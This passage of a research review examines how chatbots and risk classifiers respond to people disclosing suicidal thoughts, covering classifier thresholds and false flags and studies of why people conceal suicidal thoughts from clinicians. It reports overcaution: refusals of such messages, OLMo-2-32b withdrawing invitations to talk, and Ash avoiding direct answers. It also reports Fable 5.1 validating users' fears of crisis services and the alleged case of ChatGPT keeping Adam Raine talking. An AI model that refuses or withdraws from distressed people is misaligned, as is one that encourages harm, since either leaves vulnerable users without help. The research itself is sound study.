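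On its own, the protocol significantly reduced risk in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and datasets. On the Reddit posts, it also halved Phi-4-mini's refusals and nearly eliminated Llama-3.1-8B's. Adding the label made the reduction in risk significant in all 24 comparisons and brought Phi-4-mini's refusals on the Reddit posts below 1%.

Both exceptions were on the posts from X. With the protocol alone, Gemini-3.8-Flash's risky replies went from 16.9% to 16.5%, and it missed signs of distress more often than before. The model had to choose the level of concern itself here, and it may have judged many of those posts to be standard. Adding the label, which set the level to elevated, cut risky replies to 2.1%. So a label that does little good alone can help a model that already has instructions for using it.

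The protocol did more than reduce refusals. When the researchers partly restored the refusal signal in Phi-4-mini while it was following the protocol, refusals on the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies were risky, so the model's earlier mistakes did not return with the refusals.

Some of the improvement came from the test's design. The protocol tells models to name the danger and provide a working crisis line, and the checklist penalises replies that ignore danger or give bad resources. At the crisis level, the protocol also limits replies to about 150 words and rules out general advice and coping exercises, which leaves fewer opportunities for error. Replies could therefore score much higher on this checklist without helping the person reading them much more.

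The person writing about the night in March mentions recent suicidal thoughts and a plan, so the protocol would put their message at the crisis level. The model would then express concern, give a crisis line number, ask whether they were safe, and not help with the writing their therapist had suggested. The judge could count this as an engaged, low-risk reply, while the writer might well see it as a refusal. Research on how people experience refusals and referrals can help determine whether that difference matters.

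GPT-5-nano scored both outcomes, although clinicians among the authors reviewed the findings. The models were mostly small or open, and each saw only one post, written for other people rather than a chatbot. Nobody in crisis read the replies. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that telling a model how to respond works much better than telling it what it is looking at or removing its ability to refuse.

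### Fewer invitations to talk as disclosures add up

A model can also discourage someone gradually, without refusing any single message. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* studied this in OLMo-2-32b, a model the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 with its training data and code. The paper is by Judd, Vaz and colleagues from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, and Sentio University, which trains therapists.

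They recruited 43 therapists and trainees in the United States to play five fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors, one per message: a past psychiatric hospitalisation, a past suicide attempt, past suicidal ideation, past self-injury without suicidal intent, a stressful event, hopelessness and a diagnosis of depression. The order differed between clients. The therapists put each disclosure into their own words and, before sending the next one, recorded whether the reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited them to keep talking. This produced 829 scored replies.

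The model invited the client to continue in only 14% of its replies, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a disclosure of self-injury, the estimated probability of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first message to 0.8% at the seventh.

Nearly every reply showed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone. The odds that a reply named the risk rose by 62% about every two messages. At that rate, the model would go from naming past suicidal ideation 27% of the time at the first message to roughly 60% by the seventh. *New Sentio Research*, from Sentio University, describes a model that "says something kind, and then closes the door". As in the experiments by Goel and colleagues, recognising a risk and responding well to it seem to be largely separate abilities.

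Judd and colleagues interpret the decline as withdrawal in response to disclosures, but their design can't separate that from the effect of a long conversation. Every message added one risk factor, so the seventh message was always the seventh disclosure. Perhaps OLMo-2-32b stops inviting people to talk after six messages on any topic. A comparison with seven-message conversations about harmless problems would help settle this. The study also covers only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors.

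Someone who has just revealed a seventh painful thing gets a kind paragraph that doesn't move the conversation forward, and it may not matter much to them whether the model is reacting to the disclosure or to the length of the chat. But if the disclosures are the cause, a person who says less would get more conversation, and some users might learn to say less.

More invitations to keep talking are not always better. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT kept him talking when it should have directed him to other people. A reply can invite someone to continue and also encourage them to tell a parent, so the number of invitations is informative only when considered with the rest of the reply.

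### Current frontier models

Phi-4-mini's refusal rate is a poor guide to how often the most capable current models refuse. Of the eight models Goel and colleagues tested, Gemini-3.8-Flash is probably the closest to those, and it refused at most 1.2% of posts on any dataset. With no protocol, 13% to 18% of its replies were still risky.

Anthropic reports similarly low refusal rates for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of its current Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests about suicide and self-harm when it had no system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). It refused 0.45% of them on Claude.ai, where Anthropic supplies a system prompt. Like the Claude 4.5 results, these rates are only indirect evidence of how the model responds to people who disclose suicidal thoughts.

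OpenAI's results are even less direct. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, but overall refusal rates reveal little about how a model responds to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* includes a mental health test, but the addendum's main measure checks whether a reply contains anything OpenAI's policies forbid, so a curt refusal would usually pass.

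Instructions also seem to matter for Fable 5.1. In longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour appropriate 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the Claude.ai system prompt. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 points respectively, but the 34-point gap is much too large for chance. The 60% result also suggests that even a frontier model doesn't reliably handle these conversations well by default.

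It is harder to tell whether frontier models withdraw as OLMo-2-32b did. Anthropic's score combines several behaviours, so it can't show whether invitations to talk become rarer over a conversation. In an older test, Anthropic had newer models take over partway through real conversations about mental health struggles, which earlier Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. A model that can recover from an earlier model's poor responses is probably less likely to drift into poor responses itself, though the test did not look for withdrawal specifically.

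Anthropic's reviewers also found that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services, which a refusal rate would not detect. The same replies also encouraged users to turn to other people. Anthropic changed the Claude.ai system prompt before launch, which partly fixed the problems its reviewers had found. A user who is already wary of crisis lines could still become more so after a warm and attentive conversation.

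Many people in distress will use an app that another company built on one of these models, or on a small free one like Llama-3.1-8B. Those apps don't come with the Claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards, but writing good instructions may be the hardest part for a small team with no clinician.

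## Setting the threshold for a flag

The clinicians' protocol worked best when the model received a label showing how much concern a message called for. In a product, a classifier usually supplies that label. It scores each message, and the developer sets the threshold at which a score triggers a flag. Lowering the threshold flags more people who are at risk, but also more people who are not. According to figures from Adam Raine's family, a threshold of 90% confidence would have removed most of the flags on his messages.

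At a given threshold, a classifier's sensitivity is the share of people truly at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. To judge how likely it is that the person behind a particular flag is at risk, a reviewer also needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are truly at risk. This value depends on the base rate as well as the classifier.

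### A million users

At a base rate of 0.15%, 1,500 of 1,000,000 users are at risk. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the 998,500 users who are not at risk, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its flags are correct.

With sensitivity $s$, specificity $k$ and base rate $b$, the positive predictive value is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-k)(1-b)}$$

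When the base rate $b$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the specificity $k$ is very close to 1. Raising specificity to 99.9% cuts the false flags to about 1,000 and lifts the positive predictive value to about 57%. Raising sensitivity to 100% without changing the original specificity would lift it to only 13%. The accuracy figures are illustrative, but the base rate is OpenAI's estimate.

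The table shows the positive predictive value of a classifier with 90% sensitivity when the prevalence of the risk ranges from one in 2,000 to about one in nine.

| Base rate | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.15% | 12% | 57% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 11% | 92% | 99% |

With 800 million weekly users, the classifier with 99% specificity would produce about 9 million flags a week, 8 million of them false. If each reviewer spent five minutes per flag and worked a 40-hour week, the company would need nearly 19,000 reviewers. At 99.9% specificity it would need about 4,000. A developer who wants a human to look at every flag therefore more or less has to set a high threshold.

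### What the 0.15% counts

The base rate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out people who only hint at suicidal thoughts and people who never mention them to ChatGPT. The share of users at risk is probably higher, but chat logs can't show by how much.

OpenAI also had to detect these conversations to count them, so detection errors can distort its estimate. The hypothetical 99% classifier would flag 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. The positive predictive value would be 6% instead of 12% if the real base rate were half the estimate, and it would be 21% if the rate were double.

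The base rate also depends on whether the classifier judges users or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and at that rate only 4% of the example's flags would be right. False flags also accumulate across messages. If each harmless message had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a user who sent 50 in a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors aren't independent, because someone writing a bleak novel will trigger the same mistake repeatedly, so fewer users would be falsely flagged than this calculation suggests, but some of them would be flagged many times.

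The rise in Adam's weekly flags is much stronger evidence than any single flag. A developer could set a fairly high threshold for a single message and still respond to a rise like that.

### When a lower threshold finds fewer people

So far we have assumed that the 1,500 people at risk will keep talking whatever the classifier does. But some may stop if it becomes more sensitive, either because it flagged them or because they heard that it flags people. People also hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians, sometimes because they fear what the clinician will do.

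At 80% sensitivity, the classifier flags 1,200 of the 1,500. At 90% it flags 1,350, but only if everyone still writes. If 167 people fall silent, 1,333 remain, the classifier flags 90% of those, and the total is 1,200 again. In general, raising sensitivity from $s_1$ to $s_2$ finds more people only if the share who go silent in response, $q$, satisfies

$$q < 1 - \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Catching 90% of cases instead of 80% is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than 11.1% of people go silent. The limit is 5.3% for going from 90% to 95%, and about 1% for going from 98% to 99%. When a developer is trying to catch the last few missed cases, scaring off even a small share of people can outweigh the gain.

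The 11.1% break-even assumes that the people who go silent are no easier to detect than the rest. If the old setting would have caught all of them, the break-even falls to 10%. It seems plausible that they are easier to detect, since people who disclose in plain words are easy for a classifier to catch and likely to notice how the system responds.

Others may keep talking but say less. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five models on 2,046 messages that suggested a mental health crisis. Several responded fairly reliably to explicit disclosures, but all of them handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. Let $h$ be a classifier's sensitivity to hints. If a share $g$ of people at risk switch from plain words to hints, the more sensitive setting finds more people only if

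$$g < \frac{s_2 - s_1}{s_2 - h}$$

When $h$ is 50%, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% has no net benefit once a quarter of people at risk start hinting. When $h$ is zero, hinting has the same effect as saying nothing, and the formula again gives 11.1%.

There seems to be no published estimate of $q$ or $g$ for any chatbot, so a developer can't use these formulas to set the threshold, but can compare their results with a measured drop in disclosure. The formulas may also favor the lower threshold too much, because they count flags rather than help. Someone the classifier misses still gets a reply from the model, while someone who has gone silent gets nothing from the chatbot. But a flag may bring better help than an ordinary reply, and a visible flag could encourage a few people to speak.

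False flags could also discourage people from speaking up. Some of the 9,985 people the classifier flags by mistake have depression or a history of suicidal thoughts, and may be at risk next month. Their experience of being wrongly flagged will affect whether they say anything then.

### Detecting thoughts and predicting deaths

Clinicians have used thresholds on suicide questionnaires for decades. How well these thresholds work depends heavily on whether the questionnaire is used to detect current suicidal thoughts or to predict what a person will do later.

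A common way to detect current suicidal thoughts is the ninth question of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, which asks about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth* compares this question with the ASQ, a short suicide risk screen, in young people with diabetes. About 11% screened positive on the ASQ. Against the ASQ, the PHQ-9 question had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% in those with type 1 diabetes, and 50% and 97% in those with type 2.

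The PHQ-9 question missed 40% or 50% of the people the ASQ counted as at risk, but that count includes anyone who has ever attempted suicide. When the researchers left out the ASQ's question about past attempts, the sensitivity of the unchanged PHQ-9 question rose to 92% in the type 1 group, because seven of the eight people it had missed no longer counted as positive. The numbers are small, and the confidence interval runs from 62% to nearly 100%. A developer who reads that a classifier has 60% sensitivity should therefore first check what it was supposed to find.

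In the type 1 group, 86% of the people whom the PHQ-9 question flagged were also positive on the ASQ. At a base rate of 0.15%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a figure of about 9%. Both questionnaires also rely on honest answers, so a person who hides suicidal thoughts on both counts as a correct negative.

Predicting a later suicide is much harder. The systematic review *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* covers 13 studies that followed patients for a few months to several years. For five instruments, including the PHQ-9 question, either the sensitivity or the lower end of its confidence interval was below 80%.

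Machine learning has not improved on the older scales. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% for suicide. The positive predictive value was 6%, at a base rate of 0.7%. For self-harm treated in hospital, the sensitivity was about the same and the positive predictive value was 17%. More than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide had been labelled low risk.

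Some of the studies in the review look far better than this, mainly because of how the researchers chose their patients. One algorithm for children in emergency departments had a positive predictive value of 90%, while another for 3.6 million mental health patients had a value of 0.3%. Yet the two were about equally good at separating patients who came to harm from those who did not. The first was 10.4 times as likely to flag a child who later harmed themselves as one who did not, and the second was 11 times as likely to flag a patient who later died by suicide as one who did not. In the first study, 47% of the children had harmed themselves, because the researchers had selected cases and controls in nearly equal numbers. In the second, suicides within the 90-day follow-up were so rare that the rate rounds to zero.

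A single summary score can hide the same problem. Wen, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?*, report a pooled area under the curve of 0.83 for one family of models. This means there is an 83% chance that a randomly chosen person who self-injures gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. The self-harm algorithms with a positive predictive value of 17% had an area almost as high, at 0.80. The measure covers every possible threshold, so it can't show how many people a developer would wrongly flag at the one they choose.

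Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering each one effective aftercare. Their conclusion is about forecasts from medical records, not about detecting what someone has just written. A chatbot can often recognise a plain disclosure, but it has little basis for judging who among those disclosing will die by suicide. Even at one in 800, the rate derived from Altman's estimate, only about two of the 1,350 people correctly flagged in the example would die by suicide. A developer who reserved the careful reply for people with the highest predicted risk would probably withhold it from many who later attempted suicide.

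### Tests of chatbot alarms

Published accuracy figures for chatbot alarms often come from test sets with a high proportion of crises. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* describes a detector whose crisis flags were right 98% of the time, but 104 of its 178 test messages were crises. The detector caught 83% of those and correctly left 97% of the others unflagged. At those rates, if only 0.15% of messages were crises, about 4% of its flags would be right.

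A research team in Switzerland tested different thresholds. Five clinical experts separately labelled 200 segments of real conversations from a mental health chatbot. The researchers then gave one language model five prompts, each telling it to flag a crisis more readily than the last. At the least sensitive setting, the model missed 87% of the segments that the clinicians as a group considered risky. At the two most sensitive settings, it missed 1.1% and 0%, and usually decided in under a second. But false alarms increased as misses fell.

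The model's errors were mostly on segments where the clinicians disagreed. The researchers interpret this as uncertainty that no better model would remove. That may be slightly overstated, since clinicians who could ask a follow-up question might agree more often. Still, the disagreement means that 100% sensitivity here is complete agreement with a divided panel. The researchers recommend running a cautious detector separately from the conversational model, so that an alarm can tighten safety limits without ending a supportive conversation.

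The largest test on real conversations is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Half were from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI and a fifth has had research funding from it, so the company was largely checking its own product.

Ash can respond to risk in two ways. A classifier reads the user's messages and can trigger a banner with crisis resources, and the conversational model can offer resources itself. For the audit, the researchers had another language model check each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists reviewed any conversation that model flagged but the classifier had not.

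In September, one flag in four runs was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. They received 276 conversations and confirmed 45, or 16%. They couldn't keep up, so in December the researchers required three flags out of four. The psychologists then received 68 and confirmed 35, or 51%. The stricter rule probably did little harm, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags involved a user at risk who received no crisis resources.

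The psychologists also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the flags. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Under the December rule, the judge flagged all six and five others, which gives a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%. If the base rate were 0.15% instead of 1%, about 15% of its flags would be correct. With only six cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

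Ash's own classifier did less well than the judge. It missed 80 conversations in which the psychologists confirmed a risk. At best it caught 85% of the conversations with a real risk, assuming that all 456 flagged by both it and the judge were correct. The conversational model still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 that the classifier missed. One user had set up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the code later appeared on its own, the conversational model recognised it but the classifier did not.

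The audit counted the other three conversations as failures because the user received no crisis resources. In one, the user later wrote that an urge to self-harm had gone away after talking to Ash. Ash had given that user resources a week earlier and did so again three days later. A developer who adjusted the threshold to eliminate such failures might interrupt a conversation that was helping.

The audit also can't show whether Ash's alarms deter anyone. It covers only users who agreed to share their conversations for research, and people who worry about monitoring are probably less likely to agree.

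A model that is slow to flag users can still be overcautious in what it writes. Stamatis and colleagues tested the Ash model without its classifier, asking it 30 questions about suicide 100 times each. When a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, it answered directly 93 times, more often than GPT-5. But when asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, it answered directly only 25 times, compared with 93 for GPT-5, and when asked which state has the highest suicide rate, it did so five times. The researchers acknowledge that this could be sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance. Someone looking for help might experience an indirect answer as a false alarm, even though no classifier had flagged them.

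### Jailbreak detectors and honest distress

Lowering the threshold on a jailbreak detector puts more honest people under suspicion without identifying anyone who needs help, whereas lowering it on a self-harm classifier can at least identify more people at risk.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how often jailbreak detectors flag honest accounts of distress. Their error rates on ordinary prompts are low, but most of those prompts presumably don't mention wanting to die. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that four systems falsely flagged between 0.1% and 2.2% of a general set of harmless prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a detector that caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless inputs.

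Detectors do worse when harmless text looks dangerous. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and warns that aggressively tuned detectors flag many such questions. *SelfGuard* (2026) presents a detector for jailbreaks that can combine text and images. The researchers assembled 218 harmless inputs with alarming wording, and their detector flagged 18% of them. The other detectors they tested flagged more.

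If that rate also held for honest disclosures, a detector would wrongly flag about 275 of the 1,500 people at risk, compared with 15 at a rate of 1%. Suppose one in 100 messages describing suicidal thoughts is a jailbreak. A detector that caught 96% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 18% of honest messages would flag about 19 honest people for every attacker it caught. This estimate combines results from two different detectors with an invented base rate, so it shows only how badly a detector could perform. A developer could measure how often their own detector wrongly flags people by testing it on a few hundred honest disclosures, collected with consent.

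The closest existing test is *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran three general safety classifiers on 258 counselling conversations. None was a dedicated jailbreak detector. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2% of the conversations, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", a category that treats medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe. Counsellors routinely give advice, so ordinary counselling triggered most of these flags, rather than what clients disclosed.

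This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's and Google's classifiers, but they caught only 9% and 3% of the counsellor replies that human annotators considered harmful. A classifier that almost never flags anything will rarely disturb an honest client, but it will rarely help one either. Llama Guard caught 34%, though after allowing for its false flags it was barely better than guessing. Kim and colleagues conclude that these systems flag too little harm in mental health conversations.

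The threshold may also drift. The detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* retrains every week as attacks change. If attackers start pretending to be in therapy, a detector trained on their messages could start to flag people who really are. Its average false-flag rate could stay at 1% while more of those flags went to people in distress, so a developer would need to measure the rate for that group separately after each update.

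### What a false flag costs

Even a developer who knows a classifier's error rates exactly has to decide how many false flags to accept for one extra true one. As with withholding a method, the answer depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose, with invented ratios, that missing someone is 200 times as bad as showing an unnecessary helpline banner. The banner should then appear at any probability above about 0.5%. If the flag instead ends the conversation, and doing that wrongly is half as bad as missing someone, the probability should be above 33%. A developer who uses one threshold for both is treating a mistaken banner and a mistaken block as equally harmful.

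A classifier's score can differ from the probability that a message is risky. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of risky and harmless messages, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. If only 0.15% of the messages it then screens are risky, a score of 90% means a probability of just over 1%. In this example, that would justify the banner but not ending the conversation.

A test can also include a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues examined VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to simulated users, some of them at risk of suicide. Its scoring guide rates failing to recognise a risk as having "high potential for harm", and seeing a risk where there is none as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". The researchers, most of whom work for the mental health company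 Spring Health, found that clinicians applied the guide fairly consistently, with an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

Rating a false alarm as low harm is reasonable if the chatbot only asks an unnecessary question or gives an unnecessary phone number. It is much less reasonable if the chatbot accuses the user of manipulation or stops talking, and the guide can't distinguish between these responses. When a chatbot sees a risk that isn't there, the test marks the other four parts of its score as "not relevant", including the one for supportiveness. A chatbot could therefore respond coldly to every false alarm and still get the low-harm rating. A developer who relied on this score would have a strong reason to keep lowering the threshold for a flag.

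Some laws now require certain chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, so turning detection off isn't always an option. But the same detector can have several thresholds, with a low one for showing a helpline banner, a higher one for asking a person to review the conversation, and a very high one, if any, for ending it. At the lowest threshold, the person writing about the night in March would see a phone number above a reply that still helps with the writing.

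## Why people hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians

Research on how people hide suicidal thoughts from doctors and therapists is the closest available evidence on what might make someone stop confiding in a chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a clinician, can't send anyone to hospital.

### How common concealment is

More than half of people who have suicidal thoughts may never tell anyone. Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, pooled 94 studies with just over a million participants and estimated that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told someone. The studies varied so widely that a new one could plausibly find any rate from 12% to 82%. Disclosure was less common among people who died by suicide than in community samples. It was also less common in speech than in online writing, so some people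 may tell a chatbot what they would not say aloud.

*Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25, recruited through Facebook advertisements, who had had suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of the 490 who said whether they had told that professional about the thoughts, 191 (39%) had not. The survey did not establish whether the thoughts and the appointments overlapped, so some of those who had not may have had nothing to tell at the time. More than half of the 191 had told someone else.

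*Non-disclosure of suicidal ideation in psychiatric inpatients* (Høyen, Solem and colleagues, 2021) reports that 51.5% of 171 adult inpatients withheld some information about suicidal ideation during admission. A patient who admitted the thoughts but hid a plan would presumably count towards that figure, but would count as having disclosed in the Australian survey. We therefore can't conclude from the two percentages that adult inpatients conceal more than young people in therapy.

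Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, asked adults in 12 countries whether they had ever denied or concealed suicidal thoughts from a doctor or clinician. Among the 6,770 who had ever had such thoughts, the share who said yes ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. A low rate may not mean that patients are frank, because people who never see a clinician can't conceal the thoughts from one, and some people may conceal them from researchers too.

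People with milder suicidal thoughts seem more likely to hide them. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* reports that 48% of 719 adults who had suicidal thoughts in the past year, surveyed in the Netherlands in 2016, had not disclosed them. Those with frequent thoughts had about half the odds of non-disclosure. McGillivray and colleagues found a similar pattern, but 54 of the 191 people in their study who had not disclosed their thoughts (28%) had attempted suicide at some point. Developers therefore can't assume that people who hide suicidal thoughts can manage without help.

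### The reasons people give

McGillivray and colleagues gave the 191 participants who had not disclosed their suicidal thoughts a list of reasons and let them choose more than one. Of the 191, 133 (70%) chose doubt about confidentiality. The paper reports this as 25.9% because it divides each count by all 513 participants, including those who had disclosed and never saw the question. The percentages in the table are out of the 191.

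| Reason for not telling the clinician | Number | Share of the 191 |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician might not keep it confidential | 133 | 70% |
| Other mental health problems interfere more with my life | 81 | 42% |
| The thoughts will pass, so there is no point discussing them | 80 | 42% |
| The clinician would judge me or respond badly | 74 | 39% |
| The thoughts have become a normal part of my life | 74 | 39% |
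| A professional can't do anything about them | 65 | 34% |
| The clinician never asked | 61 | 32% |
| A professional's response upset me in the past | 25 | 13% |
| Another reason | 18 | 9% |

Three of the common answers involve no obvious fear. Many respondents thought that their other problems were worse, that their suicidal thoughts would pass, or that such thoughts were normal for them. People who think this way may not bring up suicide even if the listener seems safe.

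A 17-year-old who doubts that therapy is confidential may worry that the therapist will tell a parent, who will be ashamed or upset, or that the therapist will call an ambulance. A fixed list of reasons can't separate these worries. Of the 18 respondents who gave another reason in their own words, 11 described fear of the consequences of disclosing, including hospitalization.

Adults in therapy are more explicit about their fear of being hospitalised. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) analyses short essays by 66 clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, especially involuntary hospitalisation, which they thought even mild suicidal thoughts could lead to. Shame and embarrassment mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or they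 had more control over it.

*Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017), a dissertation from the same research project, reports almost the same result for 107 clients. The samples overlap, so the two works amount to one piece of evidence. Neither shows how serious the clients' suicidal thoughts were. If most had only mild thoughts, they may have overestimated how drastically a therapist would respond.

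The ranking of reasons is different in the 12-country study, where the most common (35.6%) was what Peterkin and colleagues call "negative internal experiences", a category that presumably includes shame. Their participants had concealed thoughts from any kind of clinician, while Blanchard surveyed American therapy clients recruited through Craigslist. Fear of being hospitalized is clearly common, but it may not be the leading reason everywhere.

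### Admitting the thoughts and hiding the plan

People often conceal only part of what they are going through. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes patients who admit suicidal thoughts but deny having a plan, or admit a plan but deny an earlier attempt. Several studies from 2026 show why someone might disclose some of this but not the rest.

Kobylski, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people for *I just held it to myself*, nearly all in the United States, who had been suicidal during pregnancy or in the year after giving birth. One had told her therapist about the thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them, because "you don't want to tell them so much that they hospitalize you". On a screening form, she reported all her symptoms of depression but answered no to the question about harming herself, because she feared losing her child. To anyone reading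 the form, she would have seemed frank, and depressed but not suicidal.

*Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness* (Fedorowicz, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 written accounts of talking to a GP (family doctor) about suicide in the United Kingdom. One woman wrote, "I mainly lied saying I wasn't actively suicidal". She was afraid that doctors would section her, which means detaining her in hospital under the Mental Health Act. The respondents had talked to a GP about suicide nine times on average, so even people who keep going back for help may hide that they are actively suicidal.

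Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, held online discussions with 30 Americans aged 18 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. A student who had started seeing a university counsellor was "very hesitant to be completely honest with her", partly because the student didn't know the local reporting laws. The researchers also asked about an automated text service to help people write a safety plan, a personal list of coping strategies and contacts for a crisis. Participants thought they might tell a non-judgemental program more than a helpline worker, but only if it kept them anonymous. Some worried that their messages could be traced through their phone number.

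That finding is the closest to a chatbot user's situation. It suggests that people may think a machine is less likely to judge them but still worry about who receives what they write. However, the participants were imagining a service rather than using one, and all had volunteered for a study about digital tools.

Some people who hide their thoughts from a therapist discuss it publicly. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (Roske, Ragnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 98 popular TikTok videos found by searching for phrases such as "lying to my therapist". Of the 90 videos that gave a motive, 31 presented disclosure as leading to punishment. Seventeen expressed a wish to avoid hospital, and nine described a hospital stay that followed an honest answer.

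Those searches over-represent people who lie, so the counts can't show how common any motive is. The researchers also could not verify the stories, and some creators did not say which symptoms they had hidden. But the 98 videos had more than 73 million views in total. A viewer who has never met a therapist could come to believe from them that being honest leads to hospitalisation, though nobody knows how many viewers do. Rumours that chatbots report their users could spread in the same way.

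People sometimes hide suicidal thoughts but admit to suicidal behaviour. For *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* (2025), Litschi, Lancaster and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians who treat American veterans and service members. One clinician estimated that about one client in ten denied suicidal thoughts on every screening question, then said yes when asked whether they had done or prepared anything to end their life. Clinicians who ask several specific questions can therefore learn things they would miss by asking one general question.

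Partial disclosure is a problem for any system that grades danger by what people say. Under the clinicians' protocol that Goel and colleagues tested, mentioning a plan helps put the message about the night in March at the crisis level. If the writer left out the plan, the model might choose a lower level and respond less urgently. Even a classifier that interpreted everything in the shorter message correctly could underestimate the danger.

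### Stigma, coercion and futility

Many people who hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians expected to be judged, to lose control over what happened next, or to get no useful help. The expectation of judgement is the part of stigma that matters most here. Researchers often group these expectations together as "barriers", but a remedy for one may not address another.

The statistical evidence on stigma is mixed. Litschi and colleagues summarise research in which veterans were less likely to disclose if they expected judgement or had absorbed negative stereotypes about suicide, but which found no such link among civilians. In the Australian survey, participants with higher stigma scores were more likely to have told a clinician. A score one standard deviation higher, or about 14 points, was associated with roughly 1.7 times the odds of having done so.

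This odd result probably comes from what the questionnaire measures. Most of its questions concern rejection by friends and relatives after they learn about the suicidal thoughts, so someone who has told nobody has little to report. McGillivray and colleagues suggest that this rejection leads people to confide in professionals instead. Alternatively, people who tell more people may experience more rejection. Neither explanation means that stigma is good for disclosure.

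Patients' accounts show more directly how a listener can convey stigma. One of the GP patients was grateful for her doctor's support but noticed that the doctor avoided the word "suicide". The doctor may have been trying to be gentle, but this made the patient feel that her thoughts were "dark and shady".

A kind response can ease the fear of judgement without easing the fear of coercion. The woman who told her therapist about her suicidal thoughts but not her intent apparently trusted the therapist up to a point. She didn't trust the decision that might follow if she said more. More warmth might have changed little, but a clear explanation of when the therapist would and would not consider hospital admission might have helped.

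Experience can justify the fear. One respondent in the GP study was 17 when she told a locum, a doctor standing in for her usual one, that she was having suicidal thoughts. He called an ambulance and then her parents, who had not known about her mental health problems, and she felt humiliated. The doctor may have thought he was protecting her, but she lost control over what happened next and who knew about her problems.

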